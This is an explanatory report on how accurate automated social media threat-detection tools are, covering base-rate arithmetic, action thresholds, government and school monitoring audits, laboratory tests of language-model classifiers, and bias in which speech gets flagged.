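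Newer purchases rely more on AI. The Intercept (2026) reported from a leaked email that ICE's acting director told staff at the end of August 2026 about a ZeroFox tool that would use AI to help keep their identities off the internet. The DHS inventory entry *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* covers a CBP tool, bought from a vendor, that detects and translates text and recognizes objects in pictures. DHS rates it "high-impact" and lists manual review as a safeguard. The tool went into operation on January 1, 2025, but the 2025 inventory still lists its pre-deployment testing as in progress.

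## Why can most flags be false even when a tool is accurate?

Suppose the software that scored Dana's post wrongly flags only one harmless post in a thousand. An analyst can't tell from this false positive rate alone how likely a flagged post is to be a real threat. That likelihood is the software's precision, which can be far below 99.9% because it also depends heavily on how many of the scored posts were real threats.

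### The arithmetic of rare threats

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, connects the two:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The share of flags that are correct is the number of flagged threats divided by all flagged posts, including harmless ones. When threats are very rare, flagged harmless posts can far outnumber flagged threats.

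The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody knows how many real threats people post. A service collects 100 million posts a day, and 100 of them are real threats, so the base rate is one in a million. The software has a recall of 90%, so it flags 90 of the threats. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 100,000 harmless posts. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are real threats, is 90 out of 100,090, or about 0.09%.

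If the vendor cut the false positive rate twentyfold, to 0.005%, the software would still flag about 5,000 harmless posts a day, and its precision would be about 1.8%. For at least half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than 90 of the 100 million posts a day.

Next, analysts read every flag. If they forward 95% of the real threats and only 5% of the false flags, about 250 false flags remain alongside 85 or 86 real threats.

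| Stage | Real threats flagged per day | Harmless posts flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, false positive rate 0.1% | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Software, false positive rate 0.005% | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Better software, then a human check | 85.5 | 250 | 25% |

Human review helps a lot, but at five minutes a flag, checking the better software's flags would occupy 53 analysts for a full eight-hour shift every day, and checking the worse software's would occupy more than 1,000. The better software and the analysts together also miss 14 or 15 of the day's 100 threats.

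The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before any flag, the odds that a post is a threat are one to a million. A flag multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 18,000 for the better software. The odds become 18,000 to a million, a probability of about 1.8%. The human check multiplies the odds by another 19 (95% divided by 5%), which raises the probability to about 25%. Halving the software's false positive rate would nearly double the precision of its flags, while raising its recall from 90% to 100% would barely change that precision.

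Multiplying the odds this way assumes that analysts' mistakes are independent of the software's. In practice, an analyst reads the same few lines that misled the software, next to a colored mark that suggests danger. If analysts passed on half of the false flags instead of 5%, precision would be about 3%.

Tools that rank people have the same problem, though it is harder to spot. The mathematician Marco Pollanen, in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), imagines a system that checks everyone against 1,000 suspicious signs, such as having been at a particular place. Each sign has a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15. The chance of an innocent person matching 15 particular signs is about 3 in 10^35, a figure an official could quote to make an error sound impossible. But the system counts matches on any 15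 signs. An innocent person matches five on average, and about one in 4,400 reaches 15 by luck. In a city of a million innocent people, that means about 226 false flags. Pollanen's basic model treats the signs as independent. When signs tend to occur together, as places on one commute do, he expects more false flags.

### Why test results look better

Developers rarely test a classifier on posts in their natural proportions, since a random sample of a few thousand would probably contain no threats. Instead, they assemble a balanced set of perhaps 1,000 threats and 1,000 harmless posts. On that set, software with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 900 threats and one harmless post, so its precision is 99.9%. On the daily stream, with the same recall and false positive rate, its precision is 0.09%, because one post in a million is a threat instead of one in two.

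A balanced test set is also too small to show whether the false positive rate is low enough. If the software flags none of the 1,000 harmless posts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. On the full stream, that rate would mean 300,000 false flags a day, so a vendor could truthfully report no false positives in testing and still sell a tool that overwhelms its buyer with them.

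Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is an even worse guide, because a program that never flags anything would be 99.9999% accurate on the example stream.

These problems of interpretation arose in February 2018, when the British government announced a tool for finding propaganda videos by Daesh, also known as ISIS. According to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, tests showed that the tool could detect 94% of the propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy". ASI Data Science, a private company, built it with £600,000 of public money, according to Channel 4's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists*.

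The accuracy figure makes sense only for a stream in which propaganda is very rare, because a tool that misses 6% of propaganda would score at most 97% on a balanced test, where half the videos are propaganda. In such a stream, the figure amounts to a false positive rate of about 0.005%. The Home Office gave the same rate when it said that people would need to review only 50 out of a million randomly selected videos.

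The Home Office did not say how common Daesh videos were, so nobody can work out the tool's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. If one upload in 10,000 is propaganda, a million uploads contain 100 such videos. The tool would find 94 of them and wrongly flag about 50 other videos, so roughly two flags in three would be correct. If one upload in a million is propaganda, fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct. The tool would work much better on a small site that Daesh supporters favored than on a huge site where they were a tiny share of users. This fits the government's stated plan to share the method with smaller companies.

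Propaganda is also easier to detect than threats. The developers trained the tool on more than 1,000 Daesh videos, and one of them suggested to Channel 4 that it might not cover homemade videos by individual supporters. People who threaten council members don't share a recognisable style. Mistakes also have different consequences. A wrongly flagged video might wait for a reviewer or disappear, and Channel 4 worried about accidental censorship and lost evidence, but there was no plan to send detectives to the uploader's home.

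### When is a flag worth acting on?

Flags can be useful even when precision is low. If one flag in fifty led to a man with a rifle, most people would want somebody to read all fifty. Whether to act on a flag depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The computer scientist Charles Elkan set out the general rule for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The version below assumes that correct decisions do no harm.

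Let p be the probability that a flagged post is a real threat. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a false flag, and C_FN the cost of missing a real threat. Acting goes wrong when the post is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing goes wrong when the threat is real, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

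p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false flag, the agency should act on anything above 1%.

The rule's result depends on which expenses and harms the agency counts. An agency easily sees what it spends on staff time and fuel. It doesn't bear the harm to Dana, who is frightened when two detectives ring the bell and then has a record that follows her, or to the neighbors who hear about the visit and decide not to speak on Tuesday. If the agency leaves those harms out, it in effect gives them a value of zero.

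The table below sets the cost of a miss at 1,000 units and invents the other costs.

| Action on a false flag | Agency's own cost | Probability needed | Cost including harm to lawful speech | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the post | 1 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.2% |
| File a report in a shared database | 2 | 0.2% | 40 | 3.8% |
| Send detectives to the writer's home | 10 | 1.0% | 200 | 16.7% |

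With the better software, a flag has a 1.8% chance of being real. If the agency counted only its own costs, it should send detectives to the door of everyone the software flags, about 5,090 people a day. Once it also counts the harm to speech, a software flag justifies only reading the post. A flag that a human reviewer has upheld has a 25% chance of being real, which would justify a visit. An agency therefore needs a separate threshold for each action, because one that is reasonable for having someone read a post is far too low for adding a name to a database.

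Reasonable people can disagree about how to weigh false alarms against missed threats, as Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) note in *Information Awareness*, a technical paper on terrorist screening. One way to settle the question is to ask the public. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland about software that screens air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. They estimated that respondents would accept a false positive rate of 14.7%, which means flagging about one innocent passenger in seven. They suggest that Finns' high trust in the authorities may explain this, and they wonder how well people account for harms to others. Travelers who had been through extra questioning might well have answered differently.

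The harm from a missed threat also needs careful estimating, because agencies tend to picture the worst attack they can imagine. Many people who make serious threats never carry them out, so the estimate should be an average over all real threats. Acting must also have some chance of preventing the harm. Finnish police interviewed Matti Saari the day before he killed ten people. If a visit prevents only half of the harm, or 500 units instead of 1,000, the probability needed to justify a visit rises from 16.7% to 28.6%, which is more than the 25% that the human check achieves.

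### The dispute over screening for rare events

People have argued about this arithmetic since the early 2000s, when American officials hoped to find terrorists by searching databases of purchases, phone calls and travel. Critics and defenders of these searches mostly agreed on the numbers but disagreed about what to conclude from them.

The best-known critique is *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), by Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in a thousand has. Given to 300 million people, the test finds 297,000 of the sick and sends nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. A terrorist detector with the same accuracy would flag about three million innocent Americans, and investigators who chased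 them would have less time for genuine leads. Jonas and Harper add that terrorist attacks are too few and too different from one another for software to learn the signs of preparation, whereas credit card companies have thousands of known frauds to learn from every year. Schneier (2006), in *Data Mining for Terrorists*, notes that a false alarm costs a card company only the price of a phone call.

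Two years later, an expert committee concluded in the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) that identifying terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Its main reason was that unusual behavior usually has an innocent explanation. The committee was less opposed to searching for patterns that analysts already had grounds to link with attacks. It thought these patterns could help people decide where to look, provided that no agency arrested or searched anyone because of them alone.

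Kim Taipale, who ran a research center on technology and security policy, defended government data mining before the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) accepts that an accurate detector can produce mostly false flags, and gives the example of one that is 99.9% accurate, searches 300 million people for 3,000 terrorists and returns about 100 false flags for every correct one. But Taipale calls it naive to assume that a system would search one database once and that everyone it flagged would be punished. Taipale says real systems start with a higher-risk group and narrow it in stages, collecting more data only on those who remain, and that their results guide investigators but don't prove guilt.

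Jensen and colleagues had already simulated such a system, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon research agency behind the most controversial screening program. They generated 1,000 groups of five people, with a 2% chance that any group was a terrorist cell. A program gave each person a score, and terrorists tended to score higher, though the scores overlapped considerably. In a second pass, the program replaced each score with the average of that person's score and those of their contacts. An innocent person with an unusually high score usually had innocent contacts, whose lower scores reduced the average. The second pass did better than the first at every threshold. A version that collected complete records on only about 10% of people still did moderately well.

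Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that the method barely helps against a lone attacker. They also noted that it assumes the first pass makes its mistakes at random, although members of a group often resemble one another. Dana's friends in the campaign are posting about the jail in similar angry words. If the software misreads her, it will probably misread them too, and averaging their scores would seem to confirm the mistake.

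Better language software has weakened the critics' argument that there are too few examples of attacks to learn from. People have written enormous numbers of threats, and a language model can recognize one without a training set of attacks, so the shortage matters less for reading posts than it did for mining purchase records. The shortage does matter for predicting who will attack. The argument from false positives still holds, because a better model lowers the false positive rate but does not change the base rate.

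Defenders say a flag only puts a post in a queue. That is true if analysts start at the top, stop when time runs out, and delete the rest. Reading a public post does little harm, and a ranked list is better than a random one. The claim is no longer true once the flag leaves the queue. If an analyst files a report on Dana in eGuardian or names her in a bulletin, officers elsewhere will see a warning about her without the 1.8% figure. European law relies heavily on the same claim. The European Union screens air passengers' records by computer and requires a person to check each match before passing it on. Wernick and colleagues cite an estimate that the system would produce 500,000 false matches a year even if it were 99.9% accurate. They object that neither the law nor the EU's top court has addressed the underlying arithmetic.

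The defenders' best argument is that analysts can narrow the search, and Jonas and Harper partly accept it. They say false positives will make the results useless unless investigators can search only data already known to contain a lot of real terrorist activity. Suppose an analyst searches only the 10,000 posts that name Dana's council members in the week before the vote, and two are real threats. The base rate is now 200 times higher. Even the worse software, with its 0.1% false positive rate, would flag only about ten harmless posts along with the threats, and precision would rise from 0.09% to about 15%.

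Two things can undo this improvement. First, posts about a bitter local dispute are harder to classify than everyday posts. If the false positive rate on them is 1%, the software flags 100 harmless posts and precision drops back to 1.8%. Second, narrowing the search helps only if it selects people who are more dangerous than average. If the analyst selects 10,000 posts that oppose the jail lease, and opponents are no more dangerous than anybody else, precision stays at 0.09% and every false flag falls on an opponent of the lease.

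Harper made a similar objection in written answers after the hearing (*Written Questions for Jim Harper*, 2007). He argues that researchers who begin with a high-risk group have assumed what they need to find out. He also points out that people selected at the first stage are already under investigation, whatever the later stages decide. His objection is fair when officials guess at the group, but weaker when they have a specific lead, such as the Super Bowl drone pilot's earlier conviction for the same offense at the same stadium.

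Jonas and Harper describe a search that Hank Asher, who owned a data company, ran days after September 11, 2001. He set his software to look for people with traits he associated with terrorists, including religion and ethnicity. His final list of 1,200 names included five of the hijackers, but Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99% of the people on it were innocent. In the list's defense, five in 1,200 is about 65,000 times the rate in the whole country, where there were 19 hijackers among nearly 300 million people. But Asher already knew what kind of people had carried out the attack, and nobody can know that before the next one.

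Courts have sometimes given great weight to the harm of a missed attack. Taipale cites *United States v. Lopez*, a 1971 case in which a federal court approved of using behavioral profiles to pick out possible hijackers at airports, although only 6% of the people searched were armed. The court overturned the conviction but accepted the method. A quick search before boarding is a modest intrusion compared with a hijacking, and 6% is a far better yield than that of any software flag in the example above.

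The argument breaks down when people use it without a limit. If a miss counts for a million units in the table instead of 1,000, a visit becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.02%. By that reasoning, the agency should send detectives to all 100,000 people whom the worse software flags each day. No police force could do that, and any that tried would neglect its better leads. In August 2001 the FBI knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an associate of al-Qaeda terrorists, might be in the United States. It gave the search to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, marked it routine, and allowed 30 days to open a case. Al-Mihdhar helped hijack a plane on September 11.

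## How accurate have the systems been when tested?

The calculations above used invented values for recall and the false positive rate. To measure the real ones, an agency would have to run its software on a large sample of posts, have trained assessors follow up the flagged posts and a share of the others, and count how many of the writers were dangerous. No agency appears to have published such a study. The public evidence comes from audits, newspaper counts of flagged posts, a little laboratory work and the histories of particular attacks.

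### Government pilots

In December 2015 a married couple shot 14 people dead in San Bernardino, California. Senators asked DHS to check the social media of people applying for visas and other immigration benefits, and within nine months the department had begun three pilots. The couple had exchanged private messages on social media before the wife received her visa, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s plans to vet visa applicants using social media are flawed*, so a search of public posts would have missed them.

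The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, examined the pilots in 2016. According to DHS OIG's *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor to Ensure Scalability* (2017), DHS was not measuring any of them against clear criteria for success. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides immigration applications, ran the first pilot and counted how many applicants' accounts it could confirm, but had never decided what count would be good enough. In the second, refugee applicants volunteered their usernames, and USCIS searched for matching accounts both with a tool from DARPA and by hand. USCIS concluded that the tool was not viable and that the officers did better, because the accounts the tool returned did not always belong to the applicants. But USCIS had set no benchmark for a good match. ICE ran the third pilot on visa applicants and chose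 some measurements, but had no plan for using them to judge the program.

In 2016, people were better than the software at connecting an account to a person. These findings cover only that step, not whether software can recognize a threat. DHS accepted the criticism and promised benchmarks. It also pointed out that when its task force started, nobody in government or industry could screen social media on a large scale. The inspectors credited the department with commissioning an independent assessment of the available tools, but received it too late to analyze.

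USCIS also wrote its own reviews, which it released to the American Civil Liberties Union in 2020 with related documents. USCIS (2020) released eight of the 148 pages in full. One review of people who had entered the country on fiancé visas covered three methods. Officers searched by hand, used scores from a commercial product to choose which cases to read, or used a second product to filter posts by place and keyword. A buyer would want to see how these methods compared, but USCIS blacked out the results, citing exemptions for internal deliberations and law enforcement techniques.

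### Disagreement among reviewers

Testing accuracy requires deciding which flags were right, and DHS's own staff have disagreed about that. The department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) sent fusion centers and other agencies about 1,100 reports a year on public posts between 2018 and 2021. In 2020 an internal team checked 348 of these reports, published between late May and early September, a summer of large protests. It faulted 23 of them for breaking oversight rules or for describing something below the threshold for reporting. An I&A official then reviewed the same 23 and accepted the criticism of only one. The share of unjustified reports was 6.6% by the team's count and 0.3% by the official's. Neither figure is exactly a false positive rate, because some of the 23 may only have lacked the proper markings.

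DHS OIG's *The Office of Intelligence and Analysis Needs to Improve Its Open Source* (2022) attributes part of the problem to training. The collectors' handbook did not explain how to tell a true threat from political hyperbole, and staff told inspectors that they struggled with this. Because staff turnover was high, inexperienced collectors were checking one another's work, and supervisors rarely had time to review a report in depth.

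The reports were also slow. For 694 of them, the average gap between collecting a post and creating a report on it was more than two weeks. Others waited so long for review that they were out of date, and supervisors then had the collectors delete them. Some of the deleted reports may have described real threats, but I&A kept no count of the deletions, so nobody can now work out how many.

### Fusion center reports

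The Senate subcommittee's 2012 review of fusion centers found that about a quarter of the 386 unclassified reports had some connection to terrorism. That share is a rough upper limit on precision, because a report can be connected to terrorism without describing a real threat. According to Security Magazine, the rest included one center's report on a Muslim community group's book recommendations and other centers' reports on citizens who had spoken at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting.

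DHS also complained that the review was outdated and ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. The subcommittee's parent committee sided with the department, denouncing the report and crediting the centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases", according to Dansky (2012), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union. Officials cited a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, which DHS said the centers had helped uncover (Los Angeles Times, *Anti-terror data centers criticized*, 2012). The subcommittee disputed such success stories.

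Both sides could be partly right, since a center might help with a few serious cases and still write mostly worthless reports. But people wrote those reports, well over a decade ago, so the review is weak evidence about the software that agencies buy now.

### School monitoring

School districts are among the few users of monitoring software whose results have become public in any detail. Some programs scan what students write on school accounts, and others scan public social media. They search for signs of suicide and self-harm as well as violence, which together are far more common than political threats.

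The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, signed a $162,000 contract in 2023 for Gaggle, which uses AI to scan students' accounts. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* reported that alerts soon overwhelmed the staff, which the superintendent blamed on a lack of training. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reported an Associated Press analysis of the district's records, which found that Gaggle had raised more than 1,200 incidents in ten months and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 came from homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health", and it deleted a photography class's pictures after wrongly detecting nudity. The district later adjusted the settings.

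Precision in Lawrence was therefore a little over a third, much better than in the earlier examples of rare threats. But the target was broad, and an incident that officials took seriously might have needed only a talk with a counselor. Officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" means 50, and all fell within those ten months, about 4% of the alerts were urgent. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle* reports that the district let the contract end in summer 2025.

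In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, officers said that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under a state mental health law, or about one for every seven alerts. This rate measures how often officials acted, and some of the hospitalized students may have been in no danger.

Officials can also act on plainly doubtful alerts. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old's friends had teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican". When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message and police arrested her the same morning. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that he wished the school had treated it as "a teachable moment", but Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police.

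Vendors offer their own evidence. MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, a set of records about the Lawrence program, cites a survey in which 95% of Gaggle users said it helped keep students safe. Users of monitoring software also reported that over two years it had helped prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 students enrolled. That figure can't be right, because it works out to 250 suicides prevented per 100,000 students per year, while about 15 in every 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 24 die by suicide each year. The respondents probably counted every student whom staff had spoken to after an alert. Those conversations may help students, but schools need staff to hold them. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher quoted by Newsday, said that more alerts would not improve suicide prevention in schools without enough counselors.

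Social Sentinel is closer to the tools that police use, because it scanned public social media for threats and often sent its alerts to campus police. For *The Black Box* (2022), Dallas Morning News reporters obtained more than 4,200 posts that the service had flagged to four colleges between 2015 and 2019, and judged that none contained an imminent, serious threat of violence or self-harm. If those posts are typical, fewer than about one flag in 1,400 contained such a threat, at 95% confidence. The flagged material included song lyrics, Bible verses, a joke about Hamburger Helper and a fishing tournament with a spear gun as a prize. The name "Trump" appeared at least 75 times.

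People who used the service gave similar estimates. An administrator at North Carolina A&T put false positives at 90%. The police chief at the University of North Texas defended the system but said that 99.9% of its messages needed no action. The company told colleges that it had cut irrelevant alerts by more than half at first and eventually by 90%. But if 999 of every 1,000 alerts are irrelevant, removing 90% of those still leaves about 100 for each useful one.

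Reporters asked 38 colleges for cases in which the service had helped prevent a suicide or a shooting, and found no student whose life an alert had saved. In two cases it may have helped people who were not students. A former police chief at Florida State University credited it with saving a student there, but he did not answer the reporters' questions. The service's current owner, Navigate360, called the findings inaccurate and "significantly outdated". Its chief executive said the company prefers to err on the side of caution and that, after receiving alerts, school staff had stopped children from killing themselves, but he named no college case.

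Ari Sen, a journalist, tried to measure the service's accuracy with 1,236 tweets, of which the service had flagged nearly 400. The flagged tweets came from *Your Dumb Tweets Are Getting Flagged*, a 2019 BuzzFeed News investigation. In one case it described, the service alerted a school district in Texas after a 13-year-old in Washington state threatened to kill a sitcom character if he didn't fall in love. The unflagged tweets came from the same users at about the same time. Sen labeled every tweet by hand and judged about 25 of the flagged ones to be threatening, a precision of 6.5%. The service's accuracy across all the tweets was 69.6%, while a program that flagged nothing would have scored above 95%.

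One person did all the labeling, which is a weakness. Sen also reports that a program built in a few hours did better, with a precision of 31% and an accuracy of 57.4%. Those two figures are inconsistent, because with so few threats in the set, a precision of 31% would mean an accuracy of around 90% or more. The figures for Social Sentinel, however, are consistent with each other and with what its customers said.

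### Laboratory tests

Most laboratory work on harmful text concerns hate speech or extremism. It is only indirect evidence of how accurately systems detect threats, because a post can be hateful without threatening anyone, and a threat such as "Finally found where he parks. Thursday, then." contains no hateful language.

The most recent example of this work is Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*. They wanted to know how much extremist writing is in Dolma, an open collection of text used to train language models. They drew a random sample of 200,000 documents and had four language models flag the extremist ones. The models worked from written definitions, without any labeled examples, much as an agency might use them. There were three definitions, one from the British government and two from researchers, J. M. Berger and Alex Schmid. A fifth model, GPT-4o mini, then checked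 each flagged document. These are the results when each model could apply any of the three definitions:

| Model | Documents flagged | Upheld by GPT-4o mini | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1,262 | 280 | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 986 | 274 | 28% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 526 | 241 | 46% |
| Gemma 4 | 390 | 217 | 56% |

Given the same instructions and documents, Llama flagged more than three times as many documents as Gemma. Llama was also inconsistent, because it flagged 1,356 documents when it had only Berger's definition and fewer when it could apply all three definitions, which should catch everything that Berger's does alone.

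Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read 30 documents that both Gemma and GPT-4o mini had classified as extremist, ten for each definition. She judged ten of the 30 to be extremist, and only two of those called for violence. Six others were hate speech without extremist ideas, and four were news articles about extremists. Precision after two rounds of automated checking was therefore about a third, though with such a small sample the true figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The wording of the definition also seemed to matter. Five of the ten documents found with the British definition were extremist, compared with three of ten for Schmid's and two of ten for Berger's.

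These were mid-sized models that run on one or two graphics processors, and the strongest models available in December 2026 would probably perform better on these documents. The researchers did not measure recall because they could not reread all the rejected documents, and a small random sample of them would have contained too few extremist texts for a reliable estimate. An agency trying to estimate how many threats its software misses would face the same problem.

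A laboratory score also applies only to text like that in the test. Slang, targets and jokes differ between platforms and change from year to year, so a classifier often does worse on a site or community outside its training data. Nikolaev and Mattheis found a version of this problem in four of the 30 documents, which were about local politics outside Europe and the English-speaking world. Mattheis could not tell whether they were extremist. A model would have no better grounds for deciding, and these four documents had already passed two models.

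### Plots found and warnings missed

Monitoring has found real dangers. The fusion center in Sacramento spotted the Super Bowl drone pilot, and police could confirm the threat by seizing the drone. Other cases are harder to judge. At an arts school in West Palm Beach, monitoring software caught something threatening that two students had typed about a teacher and then deleted. A classmate told Lurye that "they were taken away like five minutes later", but it is unclear whether the students meant the threat. Social Sentinel's co-founder, Gary Margolis, told Education Week (2019) about a college student who had threatened on Twitter to shoot his professor over an early exam. Police arrested the student, who said he had intended no harm. Margolis argued that it was unfair to dwell on false positives because the benefits of what the service caught far outweighed them.

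The cases an agency cites as successes show that it detected some real threats, but not how many it missed or how many harmless people it investigated.

The best-documented miss is the attack on the U.S. Capitol on January 6, 2021. The Government Accountability Office's *Capitol Attack* (2023) concluded that all ten agencies it reviewed had identified potential threats of violence beforehand, and that the FBI and the Capitol Police had identified credible ones. Some agencies did not fully process the information or did not share it. Roll Call (2023) reported that the FBI did not follow its own procedures for some tips from social media companies, and so failed to pass critical information to its partners.

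Staff at I&A, the DHS intelligence office, found the posts and decided not to report them. DHS OIG's *I&A Identified Threats prior to January 6, 2021* (2022) reconstructs the week from messages between collectors. On December 29, the office's counterterrorism analysts sent an urgent request for any sign of weapons or planned violence. Over the next few days, five collectors recorded posts about bringing weapons and targeting the police and the Capitol. One user claimed that there would not be enough officers to stop all the armed people coming. On January 2, a collector who had found people sharing a map of the building's entrances and exits told a colleague, "I feel like people are actually going to try and hurt politicians." The next morning, two collectors discussed posts about storming Congress and hanging politicians, and agreed that they did not meet the threshold for a report. One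 collector submitted a report on January 5, and I&A sent it out on January 8.

The office also failed to report one threat because of a clerical error. On December 21, a colleague in the field passed on a tip about a man who told an online group that he planned to kill at least 50 protesters. A collector replied that she couldn't find something she needed, and the colleague later admitted that the email had "slipped away".

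Inspectors gave several reasons for the lack of reports. Of the 21 collectors, 16 had been in the job for less than a year, and their training had been poor. Collectors also feared repeating a scandal from July 2020, when I&A compiled reports on journalists covering protests in Portland, Oregon, and withdrew them after heavy criticism. New guidance in October required lawyers and an oversight officer to clear every report related to the election. By January, staff hesitated to report people who were planning violence.

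The collectors could easily have taken talk of hanging politicians as hyperbole, much like Dana's line about heads, and each post on its own probably was. But the department's rules did not require them to judge each post separately. They could also report information showing a risk of violence in a heightened threat environment, and dozens of angry posts about one building on one date would seem to qualify. A classifier that scores posts one at a time would have missed the same pattern.

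I&A emailed some threat information to selected partners in Washington before the attack. Collecting more would have helped little, since the office already had the posts. Software that raised more flags for the same inexperienced staff might have made matters worse.

### What agencies and vendors have not published

No US agency or vendor appears to have published a precision or recall figure for threat detection on a real stream of posts. The closest equivalent is the British government's claim about Daesh propaganda videos. Lurye found that school monitoring companies do not disclose their false alert rates, so the public learns them only where a district keeps its own count, as Lawrence did. I&A could count its reports but did not track what happened to the people in them. USCIS compared automated screening with officers' own searches and has kept the results secret for a decade.

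A campus police lieutenant at the University of Texas at Dallas, which began using Social Sentinel in 2018, wrote to his chief to ask whether the company had any data, "not anecdotal", on its success in preventing harm. The chief forwarded the email to a company employee, who didn't answer the question, according to The Dallas Morning News. The university stopped using the service in 2021.

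## Whose speech is wrongly flagged most often?

A tool can be accurate overall and still wrongly flag some groups far more often than others. Software that wrongly flags one harmless post in a thousand might flag one in a hundred harmless posts in Arabic and almost none about gardening. These differences have three sources. Agencies choose whose speech to search for. The people who label the training examples bring their own ideas of what sounds dangerous. Even with good labels, the model is less accurate on some kinds of language than others.

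### Whom agencies search for

Between 2014 and 2016 the Boston police's fusion center used a search tool called Geofeedia. Analysts chose words and an area, and the tool emailed them when somebody there posted one of the words. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts obtained about 1,900 of these alerts, which Eledroos and Crockford (2018) analyzed. Police had filed around 67% of them under "Islamic Extremist Terminology". That heading covered ISIS and similar groups, but also "ummah" (community) and "jannah" (paradise), which are common words among Muslims. One alert concerned a person who had used "ummah" while asking Muslims to join the annual Walk for Hunger.

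Eledroos and Crockford found no post that appeared to link its writer to terrorism or other violence. The posts about ISIS were jokes or comments on the news. These false positives came from an overly broad category, since Geofeedia found exactly the words analysts entered. Police also tracked "#blacklivesmatter" and "#muslimlivesmatter", and their searches picked up a Facebook post by city councilor Tito Jackson about homelessness and poverty.

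Boston's police had reason to worry about Islamist terrorism, since two brothers had bombed the city's marathon in 2013 and killed three people. The police called the ACLU's conclusions misguided, Fox News reported, and said the program had helped them monitor events that might draw crowds. They also said that analysts vetted the alerts and discarded the irrelevant ones. That would limit the harm, though the documents don't show whether police kept or shared any of the posts. The alerts that may have helped with arrests concerned young people who rode dirt bikes, not religion.

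Boston no longer uses Geofeedia, but its fusion center still monitors social media with other companies' software and with accounts under false names. According to the Brennan Center (2026), which spent six years getting the records, the center has no policy on when analysts may target a person. Analysts may look more regularly at the accounts of someone who promotes a public event. They also run broad searches for demonstrations, some with little or no connection to Boston. The center keeps no central audit trail, so nobody can easily count the searches about Muslims, protesters or any other group. The police have been drafting social media rules since February 2022 and have not finished them. Another Boston unit watches relatives and associates of suspected gang members, and the department's gang database includes people whom officers added only for wearing Chicago Bulls clothes or certain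 sneakers.

Which groups are wrongly flagged depends on the politics of the time. *The Modern Militia Movement*, a report that Missouri's fusion center sent to police in February 2009, described militia members as usually supporting Ron Paul, Bob Barr or Chuck Baldwin, who had all run for president the year before. Many peaceful drivers had Ron Paul bumper stickers, and the state withdrew the report within weeks.

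In January 2023 the FBI's office in Richmond, Virginia, circulated a memo on "radical-traditionalist" Catholics. The office wrote it after a case involving a violent extremist who had attended a traditionalist church, and it suggested recruiting informants in such congregations. The FBI withdrew the memo in February, after a former agent made it public. The Justice Department's inspector general later criticized the analysis but found no malicious intent.

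People wrote both documents without a scoring program, but an analyst could turn either into search terms in a few minutes. The reasoning resembles Boston's in treating a belief as a sign of violence because some violent people hold it. NSPM-7 applies this reasoning mostly to left-wing beliefs, but the Missouri report applied it to right-wing ones, which might make conservatives less comfortable with NSPM-7.

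### How people labeled the training examples

An agency can change its search terms in an afternoon, but developers reuse the same collections of labeled examples for years. The best evidence on labeling concerns classifiers for hate speech and offensive language, which learn from human labels as threat classifiers do.

Much of that evidence concerns African American English, which many Black Americans speak and which has its own consistent grammar. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, a scoring tool from Google's parent company. Perspective rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, 95% toxic.

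Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on each of two large collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labeled, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The first classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly marked 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive.

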